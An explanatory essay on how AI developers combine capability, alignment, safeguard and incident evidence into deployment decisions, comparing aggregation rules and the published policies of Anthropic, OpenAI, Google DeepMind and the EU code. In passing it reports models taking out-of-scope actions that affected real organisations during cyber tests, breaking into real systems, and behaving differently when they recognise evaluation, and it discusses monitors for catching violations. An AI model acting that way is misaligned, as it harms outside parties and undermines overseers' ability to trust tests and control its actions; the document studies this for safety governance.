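# Combining Different Evaluation Results into One Decision to Deploy an AI Model

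## What has to be combined, and how to put it in comparable form

A deployment judgment is a developer's decision, based on all the evidence together, to release, restrict, delay or withhold an AI model. By the time a large model is ready, its developer usually has scores on tests of dangerous skills, records of the model's behavior in simulated work, results of attempts to break its protections, written opinions from outside specialists, and reports of things that have already gone wrong. These kinds of evidence have no common unit. An aggregation rule is a stated method for turning several results into one verdict, and the choice of rule matters because two sensible rules can produce opposite verdicts from the same results.

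The decision has more than two possible outcomes. A developer can release the model to everyone, give it only to vetted users, delay it for more work and testing, keep it for its own staff, or not use it at all. These options can also be combined. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model released under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. (A safeguard is any measure that prevents or limits harm from a model, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring or restricted access.) Internal use needs its own decision, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers a review that comes before internal deployment. A rule that gives only a pass or a fail is therefore incomplete, because after a fail someone still has to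 choose among the four options other than full release.

### The kinds of evidence

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including harmful things, when testers push it to do its best. A system card is the document of test results that a developer publishes with a model, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 contains several capability evaluations. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. This judgment, which Anthropic holds "with some uncertainty", places the model between two thresholds.

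An alignment evaluation tests what a model tends to do, such as whether it respects limits or deceives. A good result is weaker evidence if the model showed evaluation awareness, meaning it recognized that it was, or might be, under test.

In a safeguard test, people try to get past a model's refusals and filters. A technique that gets past them is called a jailbreak. For the same release, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. How reassuring this is depends on how hard the testers looked.

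Experts often give their judgments in prose. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought it "unlikely", though it was uncertain, that the model could fully automate AI research and development. METR also explained what this opinion was based on, which readers need to know to weigh it. METR had access to the model through the programming interface and some information from Anthropic, and it worked under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit METR's draft before METR signed off the final text.

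Incident records are the last kind of result to combine. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, published a report on its cybersecurity tests of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. This count can be turned into a rate because the total number of runs is known. Many incident records have no such total, and the number of incidents then depends on the search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems, but missed a batch of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million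 transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first filter flagged, and found no further case as severe.

Evaluation results for a single model are usually mixed. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model had the highest rate of helping with legitimate security tasks of any model compared, but also the lowest rate of refusing malicious requests. In long conversations, it improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations.

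### Four families of rule

Under the minimum rule, or weakest-link rule, the worst result determines the verdict, so every result has to pass. Averaging converts the results to scores, weights them and compares the total with a threshold. The Bayesian approach starts from a probability that the model is dangerous and revises it with each result. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Reviewers accept or reject that argument.

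Averaging is a compensatory rule, meaning that a good result on one dimension can make up for a bad one on another. The minimum rule is non-compensatory, because one bad result is enough to block approval (a veto), however good the others are. Bayesian updating is compensatory for evidence about a single hypothesis, since enough favourable evidence outweighs an unfavourable item. A safety case can be either, depending on whether its author writes the supporting claims as alternatives or as joint requirements.

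### Preparing a single result

Before evaluators can apply any rule, they need to record each result with the claim it supports or undermines, the harm pathway it bears on, the test conditions, and the uncertainty. A harm pathway is a specific chain of events by which a deployed model could cause serious harm. The table records this information for three results from Anthropic's models. The third comes from the Mythos 5.1 system card, which includes a simulated influence campaign.

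| | Cybersecurity test runs | METR's opinion | Influence-campaign test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model stays within the scope of its task | The model cannot fully automate AI research | The model cannot run an effective covert campaign |
| Harm pathway | An agent with internet access breaks into an outsider's system | AI development outruns human oversight | A user manipulates the public at scale |
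| Conditions | Internet on, cyber safeguards off | Interface access, plus information from the developer | Variant without safeguards, simulated human targets |
| Uncertainty | 9 of 43 runs, or 21%; 95% interval about 11% to 35% | "Unlikely", with no number | Test apparently saturated |

The interval in the first column is wide. It is calculated from the count alone, assuming the 43 runs were independent. The test conditions matter at least as much, because the institute deliberately left internet access on and the general release's safeguards were off. The result is therefore evidence about the model's tendencies, but only indirect evidence about the product that ordinary customers use. Tested and deployed systems often differ in this way.

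The score on the influence test fell within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. But the test appeared saturated, meaning it had little room left to distinguish a strong model from a stronger one, and its targets were simulated. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive. Recording it as a pass or a fail would have been wrong, so the common format for results should also allow "inconclusive".

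### Witnesses and checklist items

Some evaluation results are evidence about the same claim, such as the results of three test suites that all look for serious violations by the same model. Other results bear on different requirements, each of which must be met. For example, the strength of the misuse safeguards and the detection rate of the monitoring system bear on separate requirements.

It helps to imagine one good result and one bad one when deciding whether two results are evidence about the same question or checks on separate requirements. If they are about the same question, they conflict. At least one is misleading, or luck played a part, and evaluators have to work out which to believe. If they check separate requirements, they don't conflict, just as a car can have working brakes and an empty fuel tank.

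Several pieces of evidence for the same claim can together justify more confidence than any one of them does alone. Anthropic's *Risk Report* bases its claim that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" in Anthropic's models on four supporting claims, two graded "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". The higher confidence is justified if the four lines of evidence are reasonably independent, and much less so if a single mistake could undermine all four. Evidence does not accumulate in this way across separate requirements that must each be met. The report also claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that its account of the possible threats is sufficient. More evidence for the claim about capabilities would not fill a gap in the list of threats.

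If a developer requires a model to pass every one of several tests that measure the same thing, one noisy result can block a safe model, and this becomes more likely as tests are added. The opposite mistake is to pool the results for separate requirements as if they were all evidence on one question. The developer may then deploy a model that fails one requirement because it did well on the others.

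It is not always obvious whether two tests measure the same skill. A biology test on planning and another on laboratory work might measure one skill or two, depending on how the developer words the claim. This is a good reason to write the claim down before looking at the scores.

### Why nobody can average "medium" and "high"

Even a well-prepared result may be on a scale that does not support the arithmetic needed to combine it with others. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, distinguished four types of scale, two of which matter most here. An ordinal scale gives only order, so each value x can be replaced by f(x) for any increasing function f. An interval scale also has equal steps, so x can be replaced only by ax + b, with a greater than zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the Mohs scale of mineral hardness as an example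 of an ordinal scale and the Celsius scale as an example of an interval scale. It adds that when people rate their agreement from 1 to 7, there is no obvious reason to think that the step from 5 to 6 equals the step from 6 to 7. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, applies Stevens's types to AI and classifies leaderboard rank as ordinal, because it shows that model A is better than model B but not by how much.

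Risk tiers are ordinal. Suppose one model has a "medium" rating for both biology and cybersecurity, and another has a "low" rating for biology and a "high" rating for cybersecurity. To average the tiers, someone must first turn them into numbers, and any numbers that increase with the risk tier are consistent with the ordering.

| Numbers for low, medium, high | Average, medium and medium | Average, low and high | Riskier model |
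|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| 1, 2, 5 | 2 | 3 | The low-and-high model |
| 1, 4, 5 | 4 | 3 | The medium-and-medium model |

The facts about the two models are the same in every row, so the ranking depends entirely on the choice of numbers. One attraction of the minimum rule is that its result doesn't depend on this choice, since the second model's worst tier is "high" under all three codings. But comparing tiers across dimensions still requires assuming that "high" in biology and "high" in cybersecurity are comparably dangerous.

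Researchers have long disagreed about how strictly to apply the rule against averaging ordinal data. Stevens himself allowed that doing so "leads to fruitful results" in many instances, and attributed the error to unequal steps between ranks. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, objected that people who use Stevens's typology to guide data analysis ignore long-standing criticisms of it. By contrast, *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026), which covers research into human-computer interaction, reports wide agreement that single rating items should not go into models that assume equal steps. Evaluators deciding whether to deploy a model can mostly avoid this dispute by recoding the tiers in a few other ways that preserve their order and checking whether the verdict changes. If it does, they should not base the decision on the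 average.

One alternative is to report the share of cases at or above a cut-off. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this with a 1-to-10 scale for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means that the awareness connects to a concrete choice by the model. Anthropic publishes the share of transcripts that score in this range, which is 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2.

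A cut-off brings a different risk, because graders who rank answers in the same order may still disagree widely about which ones are acceptable. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, give the example of a worker who rates five AI-written case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, where 7 or higher is acceptable, and an AI judge that rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Both put the summaries in the same order, but the worker accepts three and the judge accepts none. Their audit of 33 configurations of AI judges found the same problem on real data. Every configuration ranked answers better than chance, but their estimates of the share of acceptable answers ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, compared with 61.1% for workers with experience in the occupation. AI judges now grade many safety tests, so a developer who compares their scores with a fixed cut-off should check that the judge agrees with people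 about which answers meet it, and not only about how the answers rank.

### Every test score is already a summary

The choice between averaging results and requiring a pass on all of them also comes up within a single test, and it is usually made before the person deciding whether to deploy sees a score. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports both the average share of grading criteria that an answer meets and the share of answers that meet every criterion. A model that meets nine out of ten criteria on every question would get 90% on the first score and zero on the second.

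*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured a gap of this kind on easy questions. It tested 18 models on 544 prompts, grouped in families of four close variants, with tasks such as counting the mugs in a picture. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family. Repetition alone can produce a drop like this. For example, a model with a 97% chance of being right on each of four independent tries gets all four right only 89% of the time. The benchmark was built from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so its failure rates should not carry over to everyday use, but the difference between single-try and consistent accuracy does generalise.

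An average also may not show which cases go well. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) run each prompt many times, because the same prompt can succeed on one run and fail on the next. They estimate each prompt's success rate and its uncertainty, and compare three summaries: the mean rate over all prompts, the number of prompts whose rate exceeds a threshold, and the rate on the worst prompt.

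One comparison of two small OpenAI models used 80 prompts from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which a judge picks the better of two models' answers. The judge preferred the first model on 41 prompts in a single run, and on about half on average over repeated runs. The average was near half even though the judge had consistent preferences on many prompts. It chose the first model more than three times in four on 23 prompts, and the second model more than three times in four on about 20 others. Someone choosing between the models for a particular job would want to know which prompts those were.

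The worst-prompt summary matters most for misuse, because an attacker chooses the prompt. In the same paper, one of the two models refused most of 100 harmful requests almost every time, but Kher and colleagues estimated a 0.9 probability that there was at least one request it refused less than 2% of the time. A high average refusal rate gives little protection against an attacker who finds that request.

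How results are grouped also affects how much each counts. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many benchmarks on one scale, acknowledges that arbitrarily splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight. Similarly, a developer that averages four cybersecurity scores and one biology score gives cybersecurity four times the weight of biology.

### Model M

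Model M is a hypothetical model that its developer proposes for general release. The developer scores it from 0 to 1 on five dimensions, where higher is safer and the threshold on each is 0.60.

| Dimension | Claim | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse safeguards | The safeguards stop users from getting serious help with harm | 0.85 |
| Biological risk | The model gives no meaningful help towards a biological weapon | 0.90 |
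| Alignment | The model does not commit serious violations of its limits | 0.95 |
| Monitoring | If the model commits a violation, the monitor catches it | 0.55 |
| Reliability | The model does its ordinary tasks consistently | 0.90 |

The five rows are checklist items, but the alignment score is based on three test suites of 100 tasks each. Each suite tested for serious violations and found none.

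A clean record does not put the rate of violations at zero, but it does put a ceiling on it. Let p be the true chance of a serious violation on one task, and assume that the tasks are independent. The chance of no violation in n tasks is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 300 this gives p = 0.0099, or about 1%. If the true rate were any higher, a clean record on all 300 tasks would occur less than one time in twenty. The limit is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. A single suite of 100 tasks gives a limit of about 3%.

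The suites can be pooled to give the 1% limit only because they all test the same claim. If one had tested for deception, another for sabotage and the third for unauthorised access, the limit for each kind of violation would have stayed at about 3%. The 1% limit also assumes that the test tasks resemble the ones the model will meet after release. A general release could involve millions of tasks, and a 1% limit would allow up to 10,000 serious violations in every million. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 clean trials.

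Model M's weak point is the monitor, which caught 82% of the violations the developer planted, short of the required 90%. Whether bad luck could explain the shortfall depends on how many violations the developer planted. With 50, the 95% interval would run from about 69% to 90%, which just reaches the requirement. With 500, it would run from about 78% to 85%, too low for luck to be the explanation. This example assumes the shortfall is real.

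The score of 0.55 is 0.05 below the bar of 0.60, which means missing 18 in every 100 violations instead of 10. Model M's alignment and biological risk scores also differ by 0.05. Anyone who averages the five scores with equal weights assumes that these two gaps are equally important, but nothing in how the developer built the scale shows this.

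## How developers decide now: overall judgment by a small group

Under the published policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, specialists write reports on the evidence, and a few senior people read the reports and make one overall judgment about release. They do not add up scores like Model M's. The policies are often precise about who writes what and who has to approve it. Each company sets a standard that the model has to meet, but gives no formula for deciding from the findings whether it does.

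### Anthropic: from single threats to the whole

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 since July, is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. Its main product is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months.

The staff who write a Risk Report begin with threat models, which are specific ways a model might cause a catastrophe. They have to cover at least four: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, sabotage by a misaligned AI system, and AI that automates research fast enough to threaten international security. For each threat, they gather evidence on what the models can do and tend to do, describe the safeguards, and assess the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. They then assess the overall risk. Finally, Anthropic explains in a "risk-benefit determination" whether it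 believes the benefits justify the risks, and why.

The policy has a table several pages long on the individual threats, but only one sentence on the overall assessment, in which the developer promises to provide one. The policy gives no weights, no ceiling on total risk and no method for adding the risk from weapons to the risk from sabotage.

Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 is over 100 pages long, and its final determination takes two sentences. Anthropic judged the risk to be low for each priority threat, with a caveat about AI speeding up its own development, and concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test". It put no figure on either the costs or the benefits. The nearest thing to a formula is in a footnote about expected damages, which are the probability of each harm times its size, summed over all harms:

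D = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ.

Anthropic sometimes estimates D roughly and sometimes reasons about it informally. It uses D to choose which threats to study, but the footnote doesn't give a value of D above which Anthropic would hold a model back.

After internal experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy) make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to oversee the company. The board and the trust must approve the report if it relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. Requiring their approval in this case is sensible, since any developer in a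 race can make that argument.

Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each release. A model launched between reports gets a system card, and Anthropic must publish further analysis only if it judges the model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The Responsible Scaling Officer still approves relevant deployment decisions, but Anthropic might not go through the full sequence publicly for a particular release.

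### OpenAI: "sufficiently minimize"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model at the High threshold significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, while one at the Critical threshold could create an unprecedented route to such harm. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

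The Capabilities Report, one of two documents used in the process, collects results from automated tests. Each test has a score, set in advance, that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The determination also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so a score above the preset level is not enough by itself. The group can ask for further testing, such as expert attacks on the model or a laboratory study.

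For a model that has reached a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways severe harm could occur in the planned deployment, match each one to safeguards, report how well the safeguards work, and assess the remaining risk. The group then decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It can recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or recommend stronger safeguards or a different form of deployment. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

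OpenAI staff choose an effectiveness measure and a threshold for every safeguard, but the overall judgment has no numerical threshold. OpenAI does not state how much residual risk is allowed under "sufficiently minimize", or what happens if four safeguards reach their thresholds and a fifth falls just short. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, calls the directions on misuse safeguards fine but calls it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

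The standard can also change with what other companies release, so a model that fails could later pass with the same test results. The group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, and OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may do this only if it announces the change, the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and its own safeguards stay more protective than the rival's.

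One rule in version 2 left much less room for judgment. If a model reached the Critical threshold, OpenAI was to halt its development until the company had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 because models were approaching or reaching that threshold. OpenAI still used the framework's thresholds on September 1, when its *Path to Astra* designated a model Critical in cybersecurity for the first time.

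### Google DeepMind and the European code

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) sets out a similar process. The company defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. When a model reaches one of the levels for misuse, staff write a safety case, and the model can't be generally released until an internal governance body finds the case adequate. Google DeepMind describes the process as a holistic assessment that ends in an explicit determination of whether the risk is acceptable, but it publishes no number for acceptable risk.

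The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closest to regulating the final step. The code is voluntary, but a developer that signs it can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers in advance for each systemic risk, which the code treats as large-scale harm from the most capable models. At least one tier must be one the model has not yet reached. The developer may then go ahead only if it judges that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, with a safety margin for the limits of its tests and safeguards.

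A developer can choose other criteria if it explains why tiers don't suit a particular risk. It also writes the tiers itself, sets the margin, and explains in its own words how the separate risks are acceptable when taken together. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows this outline, with a section on risk acceptance and tiers for cyber offense, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still "the foundation" of its approach.

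| | Who decides | Main documents | Stated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Risk Report | The benefits justify the risks |
| OpenAI | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Google DeepMind | An internal governance body | Safety case for the capability level reached | The safety case is adequate |
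| EU code | The developer, which reports to the EU's AI Office | Safety framework and model report | Each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable |

None of these tests settles what to do with Model M and its weak monitor. Two committees could both follow the procedure and reach different decisions. One might release the model because three clean test suites suggest that violations are rare, while the other might delay it because the monitor is there in case those suites are wrong.

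### Why Anthropic gave up fixed levels

Anthropic's policy used to be closer to a rule. From 2023 it defined AI Safety Levels, each a set of safeguards required once a model reached a given capability. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". Version 3, in February 2026, replaced the lists of controls for future models with a requirement for strong arguments, and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

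Part of this shift came earlier, in version 2 (October 2024), when Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required its staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced version 3. The first was a "zone of ambiguity" around the thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Second, governments had moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, some of the protections at the higher levels looked impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND had described its most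 demanding standard for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible".

There is good evidence for the ambiguity. Two weeks before version 3, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research now took assessments "more subjective than we would like". According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of the relevant tests had saturated, so Anthropic based its determination mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Even with a fixed threshold, Anthropic still had to use judgment at an earlier step, to decide whether the model had crossed it.

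Ambiguous tests are a reason to replace a list of controls with an argument about risk, but not to give up a promise to stop when the risk is too high. If anything, a developer needs that promise more when it cannot measure a danger well. Anthropic justifies giving up the promise by pointing to competition. It argues that if one careful developer paused while the rest continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the world could end up less safe. This may be right, but it depends on how rivals would behave, which better evaluations would not settle.

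### The objection from discretion

A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that Anthropic had presented the earlier policy as unconditional. The commenter argued that if the company had always meant to be bound only when its competitors were, it could have said so. The broader worry is that a company under commercial pressure now judges its own model by a standard it interprets itself. Anthropic concedes some of this in the policy, warning that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and says third-party oversight is probably the best remedy.

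Anthropic replies that it could have kept the fixed levels and defined the higher ones loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have defeated their purpose. It offers openness in exchange: published Risk Reports, unredacted copies for at least 200 employees, and a yearly outside check on whether it followed its own procedures. The check does not cover whether its decisions were good. External review of a Risk Report is required only in some cases, such as when the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and has significant redactions. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, on balance preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep. It also noted that the reports still depend largely on Anthropic's own account, and worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

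Outside reviewers have since tested some of these judgments. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a later team had much more access, including extensive non-public data. The team agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This supports Anthropic's point that it is hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, and shows why it matters who makes that judgment.

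A more serious problem was that the assessment relied on wrong information. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap, from May 2025 to April 2026, in the filters that should stop a model from helping with biological weapons. The February report came out during that gap and rated the risk as low for every priority threat. Anthropic took a less favourable view in August. A formula would not have done better, because its inputs would have reflected the same mistaken belief that the filters were on.

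Developers can also use their discretion to be more cautious. The policy lets Anthropic pause whenever it sees fit. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026.

### How well people combine evidence

Psychologists have studied a similar problem since the 1950s. They get one prediction from an expert and another from a formula, both based on much the same information about a case, and later check which was right. In "mechanical" combination, a fixed rule turns the information into a prediction, so the same inputs always give the same answer. In "clinical" combination, a person weighs the information in their head.

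*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies that compared expert and mechanical predictions about human health and behaviour. The mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, the experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%, and the two did about equally well in the rest. Mechanical prediction kept its advantage over more experienced experts, and the advantage was larger when the information included an interview.

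The rule can be simple. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared human judges with formulas that just add up the inputs. In one case, 80 graduate students predicted the grades of 90 others from ten facts about each, such as test scores and peer ratings. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

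| Prediction | Judges, on average | Formula fitted to the judges' own predictions | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 |

The formula in the middle column is built only to imitate the judges, using no data on outcomes, yet it predicts outcomes better than they do. It applies their own approach without their lapses and changes of mood. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing which factors to consider and at telling whether each counts for or against, but poor at combining them.

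In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2019) proposed a compromise for company boards. The decision-makers list the key dimensions before they see the evidence. They then have each dimension scored on the facts, as independently of the others as possible. They discuss the overall decision, and may use their intuition, only after all the scores are in. This is meant to stop an early impression, such as delight at a model's capabilities, from affecting how they interpret the rest of the evidence.

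The evidence for this protocol comes mostly from job interviews rather than strategic decisions. Sackett and colleagues (2022) estimated that structured interviews correlate at 0.42 with later job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured ones. In the 1950s, Kahneman designed an interview for the Israeli army in which the interviewer scored six traits separately, then closed their eyes and gave an overall rating. The sum of the six scores predicted soldiers' performance much better than the overall impressions used earlier. The final intuitive rating did about as well as the sum, which suggests that intuition can be useful after the traits have been scored separately.

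Anthropic's process already looks a little like this, because it assesses each threat before making an overall judgment. But its policy doesn't require different people to score the threats independently, or to commit to their scores before the discussion starts.

### Rare catastrophes with no outcomes to learn from

There are good reasons to doubt that these results carry over to deployment judgments. In every study that Grove and colleagues pooled, someone eventually learned the right answer, such as whether the patient recovered. No one has a set of past AI releases, some catastrophic and some not, on which to fit a formula or score a committee, and a developer could not build one quickly. If one release in 1,000 led to catastrophe, a developer would still have a 95% chance of getting through 50 releases without one. At one in 10,000 the chance would be 99.5%, so 50 releases without a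 catastrophe would barely help to distinguish the two rates.

Average accuracy is also the wrong measure when one kind of error is far worse than the other. A rule that is right 10% more often could still be the worse choice if its few mistakes include the catastrophic ones. Adding up inputs works better for Dawes's examples, where every fact is relevant to one outcome, than for a set of separate requirements. A model with evaluation awareness might also behave differently because it is being tested, which is not a problem with student records.

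One advantage people have over a formula is that they can notice a decisive fact the formula leaves out. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example, a man goes to the cinema every week, so any formula would predict that he will go again, but someone who learns that he has just broken his leg would predict that he won't. The discovery that the filters were off for eleven months is a similar case.

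Still, the lack of outcome data is not a reason to trust unaided judgment. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) argued that expert intuition deserves trust only where the environment is regular and the expert has been able to learn from feedback. Chess players and firefighters can meet those conditions. A committee judging the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened meets neither, however able its members are.

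A developer can check whether its reviewers judge consistently, even without data on how deployments turned out. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes an insurance company whose underwriters priced the same cases separately. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55%. A developer could run a similar test by giving several reviewers the same complete set of evaluation results and recording whether each, without conferring, would release, restrict, delay or withhold the model. If their answers differ, the decision depends on which reviewers make it.

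## Requiring every result to pass: the minimum rule

A developer can make its decisions depend less on who reviews the evidence by fixing a threshold for each result in advance and approving the model only if every result reaches it. This is the minimum rule. If the scores s₁ to sₙ share one scale and one threshold t, the developer approves the model when

min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ) ≥ t.

If the results have different units, each needs its own threshold, and the model has to meet all of them. Such a requirement is often called a gate.

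### Parts in series and parts in parallel

In reliability engineering, the weakest part decides the outcome of a series system, because every part must work, like the links of a chain holding a weight. In a parallel system, one working part is enough, as in an aircraft that can fly on either of its two engines. If xᵢ is 1 when part i works and 0 when it has failed, a series system works when min(x₁, …, xₙ) = 1, and a parallel system works when max(x₁, …, xₙ) = 1.

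So the minimum rule is exactly right for a series system if everyone knows which parts work. Usually engineers know only the probability rᵢ that each part works. If the parts fail independently, the probability that the whole system works is

- in series, r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ;
- in parallel, 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₙ).

If two parts each work 90% of the time and fail independently, a series system, which needs both, works 81% of the time, and a parallel system, which needs only one, works 99% of the time. The minimum, 90%, is too high for the series system and too low for the parallel system.

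Requirements are in series if serious harm could still follow when one fails and all the others hold. Requirements that cover separate harm pathways are usually in series. If a model would help someone make a pathogen, being bad at breaking into computer networks doesn't reduce that danger. The developer has to close both pathways, so the minimum rule is appropriate.

A single pathway often has several safeguards, and an attempt succeeds only if it gets past all of them. Someone who wants help with a weapon may have to get past the model's trained refusals and then a filter. If the refusals stop 90% of attempts, and the filter stops 80% of those that remain, only 2% get through. The minimum rule would judge this pathway by its weaker safeguard, giving 80% protection instead of 98%. The 98% is correct only if the filter's 80% was measured on attempts that had already gotten past the refusals,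 because people who can do that may also be better than average at getting past filters.

### Five strong results, one weaker conclusion

Suppose a model must meet five requirements, and the developer is 95% confident that it meets each one. Confidence here means the probability, given the evidence, that the requirement holds. If the five are independent, the probability that all of them hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Reporting the minimum of the five figures, 95%, would then overstate the confidence that the model meets every requirement.

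Independence is also an assumption, and often a doubtful one. Without it the joint probability could be anywhere in a range known as the Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. To see where the range comes from, imagine 100 equally likely ways the facts could turn out, with each requirement failing in five of them. If no two requirements ever fail together, the failures take up 25 of the 100 cases, and all five requirements hold in the other 75. If all five fail in the same five cases, they all hold in 95. No other arrangement can do worse than 75 or better than 95. In general, for probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

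max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all hold) ≤ min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ).

The range widens quickly as requirements are added.

| Requirements, each at 95% | Failures never overlap, as far as possible | Independent | Failures all coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| 5 | 75% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 20 | 0% | 36% | 95% |

The minimum, shown in the right-hand column, is the highest joint confidence that the separate figures allow, even though the rule has a reputation for caution. A developer that quotes it as its overall confidence is therefore assuming the best case. The true figure may well lie between the last two columns, because one flawed test method can undermine several results at once.

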